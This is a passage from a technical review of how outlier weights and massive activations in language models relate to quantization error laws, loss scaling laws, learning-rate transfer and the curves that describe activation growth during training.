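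Another solution is to train models without outliers. When He and colleagues converted a standard 125-million-weight model to 8 bits, its perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4. The perplexity of their model with the Outlier Protected block and the SOAP optimizer rose only from 14.71 to 14.87. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* likewise reports that quantization harms models with gates much less, especially when it leaves very few bits.

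### The linearity theorem

These results concern rounding error inside the network. A further question is how errors in the weights affect its predictions. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive a simple law for this. Let $\mathbf{W}_l$ be the original weights of layer $l$ and $\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_l$ the rounded ones. The relative squared error is

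$$t_l^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\widehat{\mathbf{W}}_l - \mathbf{W}_l\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{W}_l\rVert^2},$$

and if all these errors are small, the expected perplexity is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{PPL}(\widehat{\mathbf{W}})\big] \approx \mathrm{PPL}(\mathbf{W}) + \sum_l \alpha_l\,t_l^2.$$

Each $\alpha_l$ is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the rounding method. The law is linear in the squared errors, additive over layers and has no terms for individual weights.

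The proof expands perplexity around the trained weights and relies on three assumptions. The first is that the trained weights are at a local minimum, which eliminates the first-order term. The second is that perplexity is smooth enough for the second-order term to be a good approximation. The third is that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in that term, is diagonal after scaling by the size of each layer, with the same diagonal value for every weight in a layer.

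A super weight violates the third assumption. The matrix containing Llama-7B's super weight has about 45 million weights. If the super weight were ten times the typical size, zeroing it would cause a relative squared error of only about two parts in a million, yet zeroing it ruins the model. Rounding normally distributed weights to a good 3-bit grid causes a relative squared error of about 3.5%, more than 10,000 times as much, and usually does far less damage.

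The law can still hold under the weaker condition that the errors are random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance within each layer. The first-order term and all the terms that connect different weights then average to zero, which leaves, for layer $l$, its total squared error multiplied by half the average curvature of its weights. A super weight may have a huge curvature, but it is only one of the 45 million weights in that average. The effect of an error aimed at the super weight depends instead on the curvature of that one weight.

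Malinovskii and colleagues used evenly spread errors in their main test. To estimate each $\alpha_l$, they added normally distributed noise to one layer at a time, at 15 different strengths. They then quantized Llama-3.1-8B, which has massive activations, with grids of many sizes, after applying a Hadamard transform to the weights to spread the errors. The predicted perplexity was close to the measured perplexity above about 3 bits per weight, but not below. The test therefore supports the law for small, spread-out errors, but does not show that it holds for every rounding method.

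Their check of the Hessian is more limited. One matrix in the small model OPT-125M has 589,824 weights, and its Hessian would have about 350 billion entries, so they checked only small samples of weights from each layer. These samples had the assumed diagonal pattern, but they would probably miss a single exceptional weight. The theorem covers only errors in the weights, not in the activations.

Despite these limits, the law is useful in practice because it turns the choice of how many bits to give each layer into a standard optimization problem. At 3.25 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 6.39 with bits distributed this way, compared with 6.64 for the best equal distribution and 5.61 for the original model.

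Later work has partly tested whether errors in different layers add up. *FAMPWQ* (2026) reduced two pairs of layers in LLaMA-7B to 3 bits, separately and together, and found that the sum of the separate increases in perplexity differed from the joint increase by less than 0.1%. But neither pair (layers 10 and 11, and layers 5 and 25) included layer 2, which contains the super weight.

Another result suggests that layers do interact. Some methods choose the rounding in each layer to compensate for errors from earlier layers. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) reviewed 60 published comparisons and found that compensation improved perplexity in 53. All seven failures were at 2 bits, where the models had already broken down. If layers did not interact, compensation should not help. The errors probably add up in ordinary use because they are nearly independent,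 even though the layers interact.

*LegoLM* (2026) compresses models by replacing their weights with shared blocks. Replacing all the weights made GPT-2 small 23% worse, GPT-2 medium 80% worse and Mistral-7B more than a million percent worse. Replacing all but the outlier weights made each model at most 0.18% worse. *LegoLM* attributes the greater damage in larger models to their size, but Mistral-7B also differs in design from the GPT-2 models, and it was among the models most damaged when Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero. The comparison does show that an error law can work well for a model's ordinary weights but fail for its full set of weights.

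### Loss scaling laws

Scaling laws ask for less than an error law, because they compare intact models. A common form relates the loss $L$ to the number of weights $N$, given enough data:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The best-known studies trained standard transformers with Adam or its close relative AdamW. This combination is prone to outlier features, and He and colleagues saw them develop in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. It is therefore very likely that loss scaling laws hold in families of models that have outliers. This is indirect evidence, since the law and the outliers come from separate studies.

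The usual explanation of scaling laws gives outliers no special role. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the leading hypothesis is that the laws reflect statistical patterns in the data, which networks of many designs can learn. The paper also warns that the exponents may not be universal and that the power-law form may partly result from overly restrictive fits. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence about the network's internal structure.

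A direct test would be to train models of several sizes with and without outliers, fit a law to each series and compare the exponents. No published study appears to do this. The closest is a comparison by He and colleagues, who report the perplexity of standard models and of models with the Outlier Protected block on a collection of books.

| Number of weights | Standard | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|
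| 100 million | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320 million | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

The paper does not fit a law to these figures, but a rough calculation that ignores $L_\infty$ and uses only the smallest and largest models gives an exponent of 0.046 for the standard design and 0.044 for the other. Rounding in the published perplexities could account for the whole difference. So over a twelvefold range of sizes, the outliers had no visible effect on how loss falls with size.

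Three sizes are too few to establish a law, and the largest models trained on 4.2 billion tokens, compared with 3.3 billion for the smaller ones. The new block changes both the normalisation and the outliers, and their effects could in principle cancel. A difference might also appear only in much larger models or after much longer training.

Comparing released models cannot replace this experiment. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in OLMo-7B but not in its successor, OLMo-2-7B. The successor had lower perplexity on WikiText (5.76 versus 7.14) but higher perplexity on a sample of web text (12.35 versus 10.60). However, the two models also differ in design and training data, and perplexity per token depends on how each model splits text into tokens.

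### Learning-rate transfer

Learning-rate transfer is a law about training, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines it as follows. If $\eta_n$ is the best learning rate for a network of width $n$, transfer occurs when $\eta_n$ approaches a positive constant as $n$ grows. Developers can then find a good learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. Maximal-update scaling aims to make this possible. The paper gives a formal proof, believed to be the first, that it does so in multi-layer networks.

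*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that developers have applied the method widely to ordinary transformers, but recent research finds it works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes the usual argument for the method as a heuristic without guarantees. The aim is to keep the relative change in a layer's output, $\lVert\Delta\mathbf{Y}\rVert/\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert$, about the same at every width. To do this, the scaling rules must correctly account for how well the weight updates align with the inputs, which can change during training.

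Outliers could affect this alignment. By the earlier estimate, an Adam update that suits ordinary tokens may change a spike token's output only about 1/25 as much. But the spike token needs little further change once its hidden state is nearly constant, so the mismatch may be harmless.

No published experiment appears to compare learning-rate transfer in models with and without outliers. Transfer works in ordinary transformers, which suggests that outliers do not prevent it, at least early in training. Outliers might still contribute to the later problems, but so might many other things that change during training. Weight decay makes the question harder to settle because it affects both transfer and the size of massive activations.

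### How massive activations grow

The growth of massive activations during training also follows a regular curve. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each layer, they calculated the ratio of the largest activation to the median and averaged it over ten texts. They did not require a ratio of 1,000 to call an activation massive, because the smallest model reaches only 83 by the end of training, although its largest values stand out in the same way. The largest model reaches 3,200.

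They describe the ratio after $t$ training steps with five parameters:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0.$$

The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly at first and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually brings it back down towards $K$. The ratio peaks when $x\ln x = 1/\lambda$, where the derivative is zero. $\gamma$ determines the training step at which this happens, $A$ sets the height of the curve, and $t_0$ shifts it in time.

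The fit is very good. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.984 over 188 layers.

| Pythia model | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| 14M | 0.931 |
| 70M | 0.968 |
| 160M | 0.983 |
| 410M | 0.994 |
| 1B | 0.992 |
| 1.4B | 0.996 |
| 2.8B | 0.969 |
| 6.9B | 0.995 |
| 12B | 0.983 |

The fit is worst in the smallest model, and the data for the 2.8-billion-weight model are noisier than those for the models closest to it in size. In most middle layers, the ratio keeps rising until training ends at step 143,000. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it usually peaks within about 60,000 steps and then declines. The formula covers both patterns, but it also implies a later decline in the middle layers, which is an extrapolation that nobody has observed in these models.

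A high $R^2$ is also easier to achieve with five adjustable parameters for every layer, especially since some of the data sets had only 27 points. A simpler curve with three parameters did worse, with an average $R^2$ between 0.63 and 0.98 depending on the model, so the extra parameters seem to capture something real. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues have no theoretical derivation of the formula.

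They then tried to predict the parameters from the design of the model. On held-out layers, the best predictors reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\lambda$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$. The design therefore predicts the ratio's final value fairly well, but barely predicts how fast the ratio reaches it. All nine models come from one family with similar proportions, so these predictions may not work for other designs.

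McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, fitted the same five-parameter curve to one layer of a new model with 51 million weights and got an $R^2$ of 0.999. In that layer, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median kept rising, to about 400, because the median shrank even faster. The curve therefore describes the largest activation's size relative to the median, not its absolute size.

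Weight decay explains at least part of the rise and fall. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept growing. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, it fell by 11%. They model the size $m$ of a massive activation as a balance between growth from the optimizer and shrinkage from decay. With learning rate $\eta$, decay coefficient $\beta$ and a constant $c$, their assumptions amount to

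$$\frac{dm}{dt} \propto \eta\left(\frac{c}{m} - \beta m\right).$$

Growth stops at $m = \sqrt{c/\beta}$, so four times as much weight decay should halve the peak. The measured exponents were between −0.51 and −0.57, close to the predicted −0.5. But the term $c/m$ was chosen using these peaks, so the agreement is not an independent test. The growth rate while decay is still negligible is a better check. The equation gives growth in $m$ proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ during this period, and the weights that write the activation did grow at that rate. The equation does not explain the later decline, when those weights kept growing but produced a smaller activation.

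These regularities predict how large a massive activation becomes, but not which channel it occupies. In three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starts, the three largest channels of the sink token were completely different. In the main version, the final top three were settled by about step 4,000. Their share of the token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

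McClendon and colleagues argue that training regulates the length of the whole token vector, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In one test, they deleted large channels one at a time, and the gradient at the sink token stayed roughly inversely proportional to the vector's length. This is weak evidence, because deleting even the largest channel changed the length by only about 5%. In a more informative test, they increased the length of the sink token's vector by the same amount, either by enlarging the largest channel alone or by enlarging the top 16 together, and then continued training. Training removed 73% of the excess length in the first case and 71% in the second. They could run this test only in the model with 51 million weights, where many channels are still of similar size, so the result may not hold for a fully trained model in which three channels account for nearly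 all of the vector's length.
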